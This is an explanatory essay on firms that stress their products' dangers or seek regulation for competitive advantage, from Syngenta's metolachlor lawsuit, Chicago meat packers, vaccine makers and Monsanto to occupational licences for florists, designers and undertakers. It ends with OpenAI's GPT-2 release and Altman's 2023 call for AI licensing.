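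Perlman also read decades of congressional testimony and found that the companies that invent pesticides had supported laws that appeared to protect the public but also made it easier to remove generic copies, which other firms sell once a patent has lapsed. The generic firms opposed these laws. The kind most useful to inventors makes the regulator re-examine chemicals already on sale and treats missing data as a reason to restrict them. Under such a law, the inventor can decline to pay for new tests without saying anything bad about its old product, and generic firms must then pay for the tests or lose the market.

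Companies do not always act this way when they could profit from it. Perlman's later work on medicines covered about 200 cases since 2000 in which someone asked the US drug regulator whether a company had withdrawn a drug because it was unsafe or ineffective. If the regulator finds that it was, generic versions stay off the market. Perlman identified nine cases in which the company behaved as her theory predicts, and only three of those attempts succeeded. A drug company that calls its own medicine unsafe risks its reputation, and harm is often easier for doctors to trace to a drug than to a pesticide.

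### Metolachlor

Perlman's leading example is a lawsuit that the Swiss company Syngenta filed in March 2002 over metolachlor, a weedkiller used mainly on maize. Syngenta had once held the patent and been the only seller. The suit sought to stop the EPA from licensing three generic manufacturers to sell the chemical, partly on the grounds that the agency had not given proper notice or answered Syngenta's objections. Perlman's summary describes the suit less exactly, as an attempt to make the EPA ban metolachlor.

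The herbicide metolachlor is an equal mixture of two forms of the same molecule, one of which does nearly all the weed-killing. In the 1990s Syngenta found a way to make S-metolachlor, which is 88 per cent the effective form. Moseley (2002), a manager at the company, explained in a public letter that farmers could use 35 per cent less of it than of the old product. In place of a pound of the old herbicide, a farmer spreads 0.65 pounds of the new one. That contains about 0.57 pounds of the effective form, slightly more than before, but only 0.08 pounds of the other form instead of half a pound.

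Moseley acknowledged that the old and new versions are equally toxic to mammals, pound for pound. The case against the old version was that it added 17 to 22 million unnecessary pounds of pesticide to the environment each year. Moseley called it "the old higher risk product" and accused the generic companies of putting private interests above the environment. One of them, Cedar Chemical, had accused Syngenta of waging an "environmental propaganda war".

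The court records complicate Syngenta's account. According to *Syngenta Crop v. US Enviro. Protect., et al* (2011), an opinion from the federal district court for the Middle District of North Carolina, the EPA reviewed metolachlor in 1995 and found that most uses posed no unreasonable risk to people or the environment. When Syngenta applied to sell the new version a year later, it proposed to phase out the old one, then the second most widely used weedkiller in the country, over three to five years. Moseley wrote that the EPA had required the company to cancel its old licences, but the court described the cancellation as voluntary. In 2002 the EPA offered to let Syngenta keep selling metolachlor, and the company declined.

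Moseley criticised the generic firms for not supplying health and safety studies that the EPA needed for a full assessment. But the EPA had demanded such data from the existing sellers, including Syngenta, in the early 1990s, and had left their licences in place when they did not supply them. Whatever its reasons for not doing the tests, Syngenta later used the gaps as an argument against its competitors, much as Perlman's theory predicts.

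The EPA licensed the generics in March and April 2002 under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, the main American pesticide law. Syngenta pursued the case for nine more years. In the United States, a company must normally show that an official decision has harmed it before it can challenge that decision in court. But at a 2008 hearing, a magistrate said that if Syngenta complained of losing business to competitors, its motives for cancelling metolachlor might become relevant. Its lawyer replied, "We're not alleging an injury to Syngenta". In 2011 the judge dismissed one of Syngenta's claims for lack of an injury, and held that any harm from the extra pesticide was a grievance shared by the public at large. He ruled for the EPA and the generic firms on the rest.

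The generic firms also asked the judge to reject the suit, arguing that Syngenta had acted in bad faith and offering two of its confidential memos as proof. He found that the memos contained only "innocuous business plans" of the kind any competitor might draw up.

### Overstatement or well-timed candour

DuPont's warnings did not go beyond its internal evidence, the independent evidence of the time or the findings of later research. Its public position in September 1986 roughly matched its scientists' private assessment in June. It was milder than the position of the EPA, whose officials were saying that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. DuPont's position in March 1988 followed the panel's measurements, and the scientific consensus since then has been that CFCs destroy ozone. If anything, DuPont understated the danger, most clearly in Heckert's letter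 of 4 March.

Syngenta's claim is more borderline. Its comparison of the two weedkillers was sound, and the EPA had classed the new one as a reduced risk because farmers used less of it. But using less of the new product does not show that the old one was too dangerous to sell, and the EPA's 1995 findings did not support that stronger claim. In its lawsuit, Syngenta (2002) relied on pounds of pesticide and percentages of exposure, not on illnesses or damage to wildlife. Its numbers were accurate, but it exaggerated what followed from them. The judge's reading of the two memos does not suggest that its managers privately believed otherwise.

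Both companies were much less forthcoming about the products they wanted to sell next. DuPont's first replacements included HCFCs, which also damage ozone, though far less than CFCs do. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them, Bedsole told Congress to be "sceptical" of claims that other technologies could serve every use. Another replacement, HFC-134a, does not damage ozone but is a stronger greenhouse gas, pound for pound, than carbon dioxide.

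About twenty years after turning against CFCs, DuPont backed a phase-out of HFCs too. One of its managers explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in this business earn their money "at the beginning and the end" of a product's life. Chemours, which split off from DuPont in 2015, had by then put hundreds of millions of dollars into HFOs, the next generation of coolants. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours's chief executive met the head of the EPA in May 2017 to discuss HFOs, and that the company wanted the agency's help holding off more environmentally friendly alternatives.

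## Meat packers, vaccine makers and seed companies that sought inspection

Unlike DuPont and Syngenta, which wanted rules that would take an old product off the market, other companies have wanted the government to vouch for a product they meant to keep selling, usually because buyers were frightened or soon might be. Shoppers cannot tell clean meat from diseased meat by sight, and a seller's assurance is worth little because a careless seller will offer the same one. Shoppers find a government inspector's stamp easier to believe.

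A company can gain from inspection even if its rivals gain just as much. Suppose a scare cuts an industry's yearly profit from $100 million to $80 million, and inspection would bring it back to $95 million. A company with 30 per cent of the market would earn $28.5 million instead of $24 million, so it should welcome any inspection that costs it less than $4.5 million a year. The company gains more if inspection also raises its rivals' costs. It can ask for inspectors while insisting that its product is safe.

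### Chicago beef and the local butchers

In the 1870s and 1880s Armour, Swift and Morris began slaughtering cattle in Chicago and sending the carcasses east in refrigerated railway cars. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, reports that retail meat prices fell by 6 to 8 per cent a year between 1883 and 1889. Newman is a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute and admires the packers, but the falling prices explain why local butchers, who killed their own animals, felt threatened.

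The butchers' national association attacked Chicago beef as "diseased, tainted, or otherwise unwholesome". In 1889 butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that animals be inspected alive before their meat could be sold from out of state. Chicago beef arrived as carcasses, so the laws would have shut it out, and Armour fought them in court. The eastern packers' journal blamed Chicago for a contagious lung disease of cattle and ignored the same disease in the eastern states.

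The Chicago firms wanted inspection mainly to help their exports. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing trichinosis, which people catch from worms in undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. Some American pork did carry the worm, but European farmers also wanted protection from cheap imports.

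At first the packers hesitated to ask for inspection, because doing so might look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. In 1884 their lobbyist proposed voluntary inspection of exports, which the packers would pay for. Congress instead created the Bureau of Animal Industry to control livestock disease, over the objections of Morris and the Chicago livestock exchange. The bans stayed in place, exports fell to $59 million by 1889, and the packers now asked for inspection at public expense.

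Meat packers got the inspection they wanted in the Meat Inspection Act of 1891, which made it compulsory for exports and optional for meat sold between states. An Armour representative later said that the company knew its meat was good, but that inspection "acts as a guarantee by the government". Inspected products sold for an eighth to a quarter of a cent more. The Bureau of Animal Industry spent most of its inspection money on the larger plants. By 1900, exports had recovered to $114 million.

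Inspection caused the packers losses they had not expected, because inspectors condemned their diseased animals while uninspected plants could go on selling theirs. The Chicago firms tried to recover these losses by secretly selling condemned meat to Americans, until Congress set penalties for it in 1895. Newman defends the practice, arguing that cooking kills most parasites and germs. But a company that sells meat after its own inspectors have rejected it deceives people who trust the stamp.

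### The Jungle and the 1906 law

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago packing plants, and meat sales dropped. Two government investigations then reached different conclusions about its accuracy. The Bureau of Animal Industry, whose own inspectors worked in those plants, accused Sinclair of "willful and deliberate misrepresentations of fact". Two officials sent by President Theodore Roosevelt, neither of whom had experience in the trade, described rotten wooden tables and workers spitting on floors where they put meat.

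Senator Albert Beveridge proposed compulsory inspection of all meat sold between states, with sanitary rules, and wanted the packers to pay for it. The packers' allies in the House rewrote the bill so that taxpayers would pay instead. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. testified that the packers would accept any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that small firms, which had no inspectors and lost no animals to condemnation, enjoyed "a tremendous advantage". The law passed in June funded inspection with public money and extended it to the packers' smaller competitors.

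The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the large packers were "warm friends of regulation" when it mainly affected their small competitors. Later events partly support this. According to Newman, the number of packers trading across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. The Department of Agriculture refused to send inspectors to plants it thought too small to justify the expense, and a plant without an inspector could not sell to other states. Other packers had to rebuild or buy separate machinery for each product. Armour's profit rose from 6 per cent of its net worth to more than 9 per cent.

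The fall from 923 to 300 probably overstates how many firms closed, because some may have kept selling within their own states, where the federal law did not apply. Newman also notes that the department increased the number of plants it inspected. Kolko's account gets the origin of the law wrong, because reformers began the campaign and the packers joined it to change a bill that threatened them. A company that cared only about burdening small rivals might have welcomed a fixed charge for each plant, which small plants would find harder to pay. The packers' fight against paying suggests they cared at least as much about their own costs.

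Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (1992) gives small businesses a much larger part in the 1891 law. It links the law to the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, and traces both partly to fear of the Chicago packers' market power. Local slaughterhouses that the packers were displacing shared this fear with farmers who sold the packers livestock. A passage quoted in Mises Wiki's *Meat packing* says there was "no evidence of a major health issue at that time over beef consumption".

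Even if this is right about beef, it leaves out pork, which the European bans targeted, and disease in living animals. *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2019) shows that cattle diseases were spreading and that foreign restrictions helped push Congress into creating the Bureau. It finds "little evidence" that the industry captured the Bureau before the Second World War. Officials eventually ordered the slaughter of more than four million animals in the Bureau's campaign against tuberculosis in cattle, despite riots in Iowa. *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2004) describes a dealer who exposed thousands of dairy herds and families to the disease. Olmstead and Rhode admire the Bureau, and Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call their book on the subject "unabashedly upbeat" about regulation. Still, the Bureau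 destroyed too much of the industry's property to have been under its control.

The evidence fits the view that several groups shaped the law. Butchers exaggerated the danger of Chicago beef compared with their own, the packers played it down, and the animals did carry disease. Newman accepts that inspection improved the meat but thinks it cost too much, citing an industry estimate that the 1906 law added three to five cents a pound, about a quarter of the price. The packers had an obvious reason to blame the law for high prices.

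### Who wanted vaccine makers to need a licence

Makers of diphtheria antitoxin injected horses with diphtheria toxin, then bottled serum from the horses' blood, which could neutralise the toxin in a patient. In St. Louis, a part-time bacteriologist and a janitor made it for the city health department. In 1901 one of the department's horses developed tetanus a few days after being bled. *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics* (Coleman, 2016) reports that the department had run out of older serum, so it put an earlier date on the new batch and gave it out untested. Thirteen children died. Parents in Chicago began refusing antitoxin, and diphtheria deaths there rose by a third that November.

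In the same season about eighty people around Camden, New Jersey, caught tetanus after smallpox vaccination, and eleven died. The city's health board blamed infection of the wound after the scab came off. But nearly all the vaccine had come from one company, H.K. Mulford of Philadelphia, and government tests of commercial vaccines found "immense numbers of bacteria".

Officials and doctors discussed whether the government should inspect private manufacturers or make the products itself, as several cities already did. Companies had fought public production for years, and Mulford had sued to stop it, so licensing was a much better outcome for them. Congress passed the Biologics Control Act less than three months after its introduction, without hearings or a recorded vote, and Roosevelt signed it on 1 July 1902. The act required anyone selling vaccines or serums across state lines to have a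 yearly licence from the Public Health Service.

Historians disagree about who was behind the 1902 Biologics Control Act. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod 2002), an article by the FDA's own historian, credits the Medical Society of the District of Columbia. Coleman argues that the large manufacturers wanted the law and that the Public Health Service secretly helped them. Senator John Spooner, who introduced the bill, also helped delay a general food and drug law until 1906, so he was not a supporter of regulation. Senator James McMillan, whose committee handled the bill, had earlier sided with Parke-Davis, a Detroit drug company, against free government vaccines for livestock. The Medical Society's statement mentioned St. Louis, where a city was at fault, but not Camden, where a company was suspected.

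Coleman's case is circumstantial, since the Service's files on the bill are missing from the archives. The Society may have left out Camden only because nobody had settled the cause. But the Society did consult the Service, according to the Service's annual report for 1902, and the manufacturers' interest is well documented. Five weeks after the law passed, Parke-Davis told the Service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us".

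The Surgeon General reported in 1903 that inspectors had visited ten plants and rejected four, two of which then corrected their faults. Eight American firms received licences, and several others closed rather than face inspection. *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)* puts the number of closures at four. The first three licences went to Parke-Davis, Mulford and another established company, according to *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States*.

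The products also became safer. Bacterial contamination fell sharply, and it became unusual for newly vaccinated people to miss days of work because of badly swollen arms. Much of the evidence comes from scientists at the government laboratory that ran the inspections, although any family doctor could have noticed that patients' arms were less sore.

Coleman concludes that nobody can separate the companies' wish to restore confidence from their wish to be rid of competitors. The effects are just as hard to separate, and a rule that favours incumbents can still be a good one. When a firm closed because it could not keep bacteria out of its vaccine, Parke-Davis lost a rival and patients were protected from a contaminated product.

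A rule's details reveal more than its supporters' motives do. Parke-Davis had asked the government to require "expert, skillful and scholarly scientists", modern buildings and rigid tests before any sale. A small firm might have struggled to meet those terms. According to FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002), the first rules, in 1903, required a qualified scientist to supervise production. But Coleman finds they set no detailed manufacturing standards. The first such standards, in 1906, made companies test every batch of smallpox vaccine for bacteria, the hazard that inspectors had found.

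The licence soon became a selling point. In January 1904 newspapers accused antitoxin makers of forming a trust to raise prices. Two manufacturers denied it in letters reprinted in *The Alleged Serum Trust* (1904), and Parke-Davis cited federal supervision among its assurances. The company said that prices had fallen. It now charged $2.00 for a 1,000-unit dose, compared with $2.25 for its strongest serum the year before. But it had withdrawn a weaker serum that cost $1.50, so its cheapest dose now cost a third more, although it was more concentrated and came with a syringe. The letters don't show whether licensing affected these prices.

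Federal control did not prevent every disaster. In 1955, two batches of Cutter Laboratories' polio vaccine containing live virus reached the public, and more than 260 people contracted polio as a result.

### Monsanto asks for rules before it has a product

Vaccine makers sought a licence after children had died, but Monsanto, the leading company in agricultural biotechnology, asked for federal rules when it had no engineered food to sell and had had no accident. *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001) reports that four of its executives visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986, while the Reagan administration was cutting regulation elsewhere. "We bugged him for regulation," one of them, Leonard Guarraia, recalled. The executives feared that without it a nervous public would reject the technology and ruin an investment of billions of dollars.

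Former executives told the reporters that they were confident the foods were safe overall, but took seriously the possibility of new allergens, unknown toxins and harm to the environment. They did not overstate these dangers, but they were prepared to use other people's fears. When the head of the EPA doubted that the agency should regulate field tests, Monsanto's executives won the argument by raising the prospect of congressional hearings on crops that make their own pesticide.

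Henry Miller, who oversaw biotechnology at the FDA until 1994, suspected a different motive. In *Why Government Is the Problem (and What to Do about It)*, he charges that Monsanto, Ciba-Geigy and Pioneer Hi-Bred used regulation as a barrier against small, inventive competitors. These companies dominated the industry's trade associations. In 1995 the main association lobbied against an amendment that would have stopped the EPA from regulating whole plants as pesticides. Monsanto sold $2.47 billion of crop-protection and garden products that year, and pest-resistant plants threatened to replace some of them. By then the three large companies had bought all or part of several smaller ones, including Calgene, which had sold the first engineered tomato.

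Miller shows that the large companies could have gained in this way, but is less convincing about what they intended. One of his examples is a North Carolina law that a trade association endorsed. He reports that an official of the association said privately that it wanted to stand out from a rival association competing for members. Miller also mentions the companies' wish to reassure activists and consumers, but doubts this is the best explanation. He regarded special rules for engineered crops as unscientific, so he was bound to look for a motive other than safety.

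Monsanto's later conduct also counts against the idea that it wanted high barriers everywhere. In the early 1990s new managers decided that research had settled the safety questions, and the company pressed for lighter rules. In February 1992 the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Loosens Controls on Biotech Industry* reported an official's complaint that three agencies might want to regulate a single tomato. That May, Vice President Dan Quayle announced that engineered foods would need no special approval from the FDA and no label. A company using the FDA to keep out small rivals would have wanted both, though it could still have valued the EPA's rules, which protected its pesticide business. *U.S. GMO Policy is Legacy of Vice President Dan Quayle*, by U.S. Right to Know, a group critical of the industry, quotes an article in *Nature* as saying that the companies wanted regulators to help persuade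 consumers while setting the hurdles "as low as possible".

Government scientists disagreed about the danger. By the mid-1980s hundreds of experiments had shown that adding genes to bacteria usually weakened them. But Louis Pribyl, an FDA microbiologist, objected in 1992 that adding genes to plants could accidentally create toxins, and that the industry had no data to support its claim that this was not a concern. Other FDA scientists wanted every engineered food reviewed before sale.

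Regulation did not always calm the public. In 1987 the EPA allowed a small company to spray strawberry and potato plants with bacteria altered to protect them from frost, but classified the bacteria as a pesticide, treating frost as the pest. The scientists had to wear protective suits and respirators, and photographs of them alarmed people around the world. Huber had observed that people take strict regulation as a sign of danger.

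The light rules of 1992 also had a drawback. Jeremy Rifkin, who had campaigned against biotechnology for more than a decade, told Eichenwald and colleagues that it would have been harder to mobilise opposition if the FDA had required tests and labels. He would surely have kept campaigning, but several people in the industry agreed with him about labels, including Thomas Urban, a former head of Pioneer Hi-Bred, who thought the companies should have insisted on them. Shortly before the reporters' article appeared in January 2001, StarLink turned up in taco shells and prompted a large recall. Regulators had classified this engineered maize as unfit for people to eat. European markets had already banned engineered foods, and some American food producers were backing away from them.

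## Florists, interior designers and undertakers who claimed their trades were dangerous

Monsanto's executives asked for regulation without saying that engineered food would hurt anyone. Members of several smaller trades have gone further, telling lawmakers or judges that their work can injure or kill people if an unqualified person does it. They were defending occupational licences, which usually require some training, an exam and a fee.

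Most of the people who collected these warnings want fewer licences. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, sued over Florida's licence for interior designers, Louisiana's licence for florists and its limits on who could sell caskets. Free-market think tanks and magazines publicised the same disputes and had reason to pick the silliest remarks. But the speakers made them at public hearings or under oath, and federal courts examined the safety claims in both Louisiana cases.

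### Interior design and 88,000 deaths

In 2011 only Florida, Louisiana and Nevada required a licence to practise interior design, according to PolitiFact. That spring Florida's legislature considered a bill to end the requirement. The bill also covered auctioneers, hair braiders, ballroom dance studios and many other occupations, according to the Florida Senate's *Deregulation of Professions and Occupations* (2011).

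The designers hired one of the state's most influential lobbyists and went to the hearings. Gail Griffin, who taught architecture and interior design at Miami Dade College, told a committee, "Buildings do not burn. Interiors do." Terra Sherlock, a licensed designer, said part of her job was to choose finishes that prisoners could not make into weapons. Michelle Earley, a designer from Tampa, said she knew which fabrics help infections spread in hospitals. According to the Mackinac Center, a think tank that opposes such licences, she told lawmakers they would be "contributing to 88,000 deaths every year" if they kept specialists like her from working.

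Meyer, in *Interior Design Doesn't Kill, But Regulating It Does*, traces the number to a report on deaths from infections caught in hospital. It matches an estimate that such infections contributed to more than 88,000 American deaths in 1995. That estimate was itself approximate. Klevens, Edwards and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating Health Care-Associated Infections and Deaths in U.S. Hospitals, 2002*, noted that no single source of nationally representative data existed.

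The estimate would be a count of deaths from bad design only if furnishings had caused every infection and a licensed designer would have prevented them all. It also covered the whole country. Florida had about 6 per cent of the American population, so its share would have been roughly 5,000 deaths, which occurred while the state's licensing law was in force.

The government's work on hospital infections concentrated on other causes. CDC's *Monitoring Hospital-Acquired Infections to Promote Patient Safety* describes how hospitals tracked intensive-care infections linked to ventilators, urinary catheters and tubes inserted into large veins. Bloodstream infections fell by between 31 and 44 per cent during the 1990s, depending on the type of unit. The CDC credited the tracking system's common definitions, trained infection-control staff and the sharing of results with hospitals, and did not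 mention furnishings. The programme didn't measure the effect of curtains or upholstery, so it can't rule one out. Bacteria do survive on fabric, and hospitals have reason to choose materials they can clean. Earley cited a study for her figure, so she may have misread it in good faith.

The Mackinac Center says there is no empirical evidence that interior design causes more fires or deaths in states that don't license designers. It doesn't cite a study that counted them, so its claim is weaker than a finding of no difference. But 47 states had no licence, and if unlicensed designers were killing anything close to the number of people Earley gave, fire departments and insurers would have noticed. Patti Morrow, a designer who campaigns against the licences, told a congressional hearing that in a hundred years of lawsuits against interior designers, none had concerned health.

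The states' treatment of existing designers also suggests that legislators were not very worried about the danger. Clark Neily, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told Meyer that 53 per cent of the designers working in Florida and Texas had never passed the required exam. The laws had let them keep working because they were already in business.

The Florida bill failed on 6 May 2011. In Hospitality Design's *Florida Interior Designers Won’t Be Deregulated* (2011), the head of the organisation that runs the designers' exam welcomed the result because trained professionals would continue to design public buildings. This claim was much more modest than Earley's and easier to defend, since by then the licence applied only to commercial work. When legislators tried again some years later, the designers' trade body, ASID, prepared talking points against the new bills that included building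 permits, jobs and the many contracts open only to a "licensed design professional".

### Exposed wires and dirty stems

Louisiana began licensing florists in 1936 and is the only state that does. The original law's stated purpose was to prevent fraud. By 2004 applicants had to pass a written test and then make four arrangements within a time limit. Licensed florists graded the arrangements, and fewer than half of applicants passed. Inspectors enforced the law in shops. Reason's *Flower Power* (2004) describes a woman who had to throw out seven arrangements or face a $250 citation for making them without a licence.

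Three unlicensed women sued Louisiana over its florist licence. Their lawyers argued that people around the world handle millions of arrangements by unlicensed florists without coming to harm. Ben Knight, a retail florist, gave sworn evidence for the state that trained florists protect the public from exposed picks (the small sticks that hold stems in place), broken wires and flowers with infected dirt on them. In *Meadows v. Odom* (2005), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana accepted this as support for the state's safety concern and upheld the licence.

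The hazards Knight described are real, since a broken wire can scratch a hand. He gave no figures for how often or how badly people are hurt, and the state did not need any. American courts usually uphold a business regulation if a legislature could have had some rational reason for it, even one without data behind it. The judge wrote that he would not second-guess the legislature and held that a wish to protect the industry would not invalidate the law, so his decision is poor evidence that unlicensed bouquets were dangerous.

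Dick Carpenter, the Institute for Justice's research director, tested the state's other main argument, that licensing produces better flowers. In January 2010 he bought 25 arrangements from randomly chosen shops in and around Shreveport, Louisiana, and 25 around Longview, Texas, an hour's drive away, where florists need no licence. He asked every shop for a sympathy arrangement costing $50 to $75. Ten florists from Louisiana and eight from Texas scored all fifty. They rated each arrangement from one to five on ten features such as balance and colour, without knowing that the flowers came from two states.

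Louisiana's flowers scored higher, with an average of 30.42 against 27.56 for Texas. But they also cost more, $67.11 on average against $52.84, and a more expensive arrangement may contain more flowers. *Blooming Nonsense* (Carpenter, 2010) adjusts for price and a few other factors, and puts Texas ahead by slightly less than a point. Carpenter's later journal version, *Testing the Utility of Licensing*, finds the two states level. Neither difference is statistically significant. Licensed and unlicensed judges also agreed closely about which arrangements were good.

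The experiment is weaker than the title *Blooming Nonsense* suggests. Almost every Louisiana arrangement cost more than almost every Texas one, so it is hard to separate the effects of price and licensing. The margin of error in the journal version is nearly four points either way, more than the gap Carpenter was trying to explain. He showed that any benefit to quality is too small or too uncertain for eighteen professionals to reveal. That still weakens the case for a law that had kept out more than half of those who took its exam.

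The scoring did not measure safety, but Carpenter raised the subject with the judges after they had finished. They laughed, and one from Louisiana said, "You really can't hurt anybody with a flower." Most of the Louisiana florists thought little of the licence even though it protected them from competition, which makes their opinion somewhat more credible. A few liked the idea of keeping out amateurs who work from home. Carpenter led the discussions himself, and his employer was campaigning against the licence, so another interviewer might have heard more support for it. That June Louisiana dropped the flower-arranging test and kept the written one, according to Reason's *A Victory for Floral Freedom in Louisiana*.

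### Embalming and the monks' caskets

Undertakers have used the public-health argument for longer than florists or designers. *The Whole-Man Total-Funeral Concept*, a trade text in the Alaska Legislature's files, describes the first stage of funeral licensing as "the embalmer-public-health concept". Embalmers replace a body's blood with preservative chemicals, which delays decay and makes it easier to hold a viewing. *Embalming*, a page from the funeral directors' association TFDA, says the procedure prevents infection and is important for "the public safety of our communities". It also mentions funeral workers' past exposure to typhoid and malaria, although malaria spreads through mosquito bites.

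The medical case for routine embalming is weak. Torfaen Council, a Welsh local authority, says that a body poses no known threat to the living unless the person died of one of the serious infections that doctors must report, and that there is no evidence of funeral or cemetery staff catching anything from an unembalmed body. *Embalming Explained*, by the campaign group Funeral Consumers Alliance, says that American and Canadian health authorities find no public health benefit in embalming, and that Hawaii forbids it after deaths from certain contagious diseases. The same view now appears in undertakers' own teaching materials, such as Elite Learning's *Georgia Funeral Professionals Ebook Continuing Education*, which reprints a statement that refusing to show an unembalmed body on health grounds "is unfounded".

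In 1982 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted the Funeral Rule, which makes undertakers give customers itemised prices. The FTC's *Funeral Industry Practices Rule* (2022) explains that the rule also treats it as deceptive to misstate what the law requires, including whether it requires embalming. The rule's text, in LegalFix's *Misrepresentations*, forbids undertakers from telling a family that a body needs embalming before direct cremation or immediate burial. Such a danger claim is unusual because it helps to sell the product. A family that believes an untreated body is hazardous, or that the law treats it as hazardous, has a reason to pay for embalming.

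Once customers could see what each item cost, they noticed how much undertakers marked up caskets, and other sellers entered the market. Some funeral homes responded by charging a large "casket-handling" fee to anyone who brought a casket from elsewhere, until the FTC banned the fees in 1994.

Louisiana law still kept local competitors out of the casket market. The 38 Benedictine monks of St. Joseph Abbey had long made plain wooden caskets for their own dead. After Hurricane Katrina destroyed the timber they relied on for income, they invested $200,000 in a workshop and planned to sell two models for $1,500 and $2,000, well below funeral homes' prices. In December 2007 the state's funeral board ordered them to stop. By law, eight of its nine members were funeral directors or embalmers. To sell a casket, the monks would have needed a parlour for thirty people, embalming facilities and a full-time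 funeral director, whose compulsory training included nothing about caskets.

The monks sued, and the board argued, among other things, that its rule protected public health. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, checked that argument against the rest of Louisiana's law. The state did not require anyone to be buried in a casket, had no rules about how to build one, and did not require undertakers to seal it. People could make their own or order one online from another state. If badly made caskets could spread disease, these practices would have been dangerous too, but Louisiana allowed them all.

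The court also rejected the board's consumer-protection argument. Families in Louisiana had to hire a funeral home anyway, and its compulsory fee of $3,000 to $4,000 already covered advice about caskets. The FTC had looked for evidence that independent sellers were harming customers and found almost none. The court struck down the restriction, saying it did not have to accept "nonsensical explanations for regulation".

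The court in the florists' case had been far more trusting. It had followed another appeals court, which upheld a similar casket law in Oklahoma in 2004 because it believed a state may protect an industry for its own sake. The Fifth Circuit rejected that view, but still allowed laws that favour one group of sellers if they also plausibly serve the public. Judges rarely examine a safety claim as closely as the Fifth Circuit did, and it could do so only because Louisiana's own rules contradicted the board.

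### Why the warning costs these sellers so little

Earley warned about what would happen if someone else chose the fabric, whereas a cigarette maker that calls smoking deadly is talking about every pack it sells. Licensed designers, florists and undertakers who describe the dangers of their trades are also offering protection from them, so the claim advertises their skill and gives nobody grounds to sue them. The claim is worded as a fact about the whole trade, but it comes close to overstating the danger of a rival's product.

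Customers also keep buying. People don't stop sending flowers to funerals because a florist has warned a judge about broken wires, and relatives of someone who dies in Louisiana cannot avoid hiring a funeral home. This keeps the fall in the profit pool close to zero in the condition for a profitable warning. Compliance costs are also low for people who already hold the licence, and lower still for those excused from the exam.

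According to Carpenter's first report, Louisiana had 332 flower shops with combined sales of $76.8 million a year, or about $231,000 each. If another 33 shops opened and took an equal share of the same total, average sales would fall to about $210,000. A florist could therefore protect about $21,000 of annual sales, only part of it profit, by paying $75 a year to renew a licence and supporting the existing law.

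These sellers lose nothing by making a stronger claim, so they lack the usual reason to stop exaggerating. Earley's opponents ridiculed her figure, but the bill still failed. The people who gain from a licence are also the most likely to attend when a legislature discusses it. About 90 people came to defend Florida's regulations. In Louisiana the monks twice asked the legislature to let charities sell caskets, and no member of the public objected, but neither bill seems to have got out of committee.

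Meyer cites estimates by the economist Morris Kleiner that interior designers earn 9 to 15 per cent more in regulated markets. This fits the theory, though some of the gap could reflect other differences between places that require licences and places that don't.

### Where a licence is worth having

According to survey estimates that Carpenter cites, about 4.5 per cent of American workers needed a licence in the 1950s and 29 per cent did by 2010. Some licensed work is dangerous when untrained people do it. As with meat inspection, the case for licensing is strongest when customers can't judge what they are buying and a mistake can do serious harm. Anyone can look at a bouquet before paying for it, but a patient can't tell a good surgeon from a bad one before the operation. Carpenter accepts that keeping out unqualified people may be reasonable in medicine.

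For trades like floristry, he prefers voluntary certificates. The Texas florists' association awards the title of "master florist" to members who pass its training and tests, and customers who care can look for it. But a certificate protects only the person who chooses the seller. Patients do not choose the hospital's upholstery, and office workers do not choose the carpet that might burn. This is the interior designers' best argument, and ASID's *Response to Interior Design Deregulation* uses it to defend licences for work in crowded public buildings, while accepting that anyone may decorate a home. The usual reply is that a fire code can set standards for the carpet itself, whoever chooses it.

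Research on whether licences improve quality is mixed. Carpenter lists studies that found little benefit from licensing teachers, dentists and mortgage brokers, and a smaller number that found better service in regulated occupations. In 2015 the court that had sided with the monks upheld a Texas rule that a vet must physically examine an animal before treating it. 600 Camp's *Ghost of Lochner still not lurking about* (2015) reports that the judges saw a rational connection between the rule and good care.

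Spaulding (2026) reports in *Louisiana Plumbing Licensing Reform Sparks Controversy and Public Health Concerns* that the state's House of Representatives voted to dissolve the century-old plumbing board and give its work to the board that regulates building contractors, which raised concerns about training. Plumbers gain as much as florists do from keeping competitors out, but bad plumbing can let sewage into drinking water and may sicken the customer's neighbors.

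## What AI companies have said about danger and asked of governments

Florists and interior designers defended existing licences, but in May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the US Senate to create a new one for developers of the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI. OpenAI had first warned about one of its products in 2019. By the end of 2026 OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both wanted limits on AI's progress. But in the meantime OpenAI had opposed several bills, and Anthropic had got one of them softened before giving it lukewarm support.

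### From GPT-2 to the extinction statement

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing from its opening lines. The company published a small version and held back the full one, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" such as misleading news articles and automated spam. Without the full model, outside researchers could not check the warning. OpenAI also suggested that governments do more to monitor the spread of AI and measure its abilities, which would have come at a small cost to taxpayers and none to the company. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

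Altman's testimony on 16 May 2023 was much bolder. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told a Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, but said Congress should not burden start-ups. OpenAI, Google and a few other leading companies would have borne the cost, as would any newcomer that later caught up with them. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, which would have put more of the cost on the businesses that use it.

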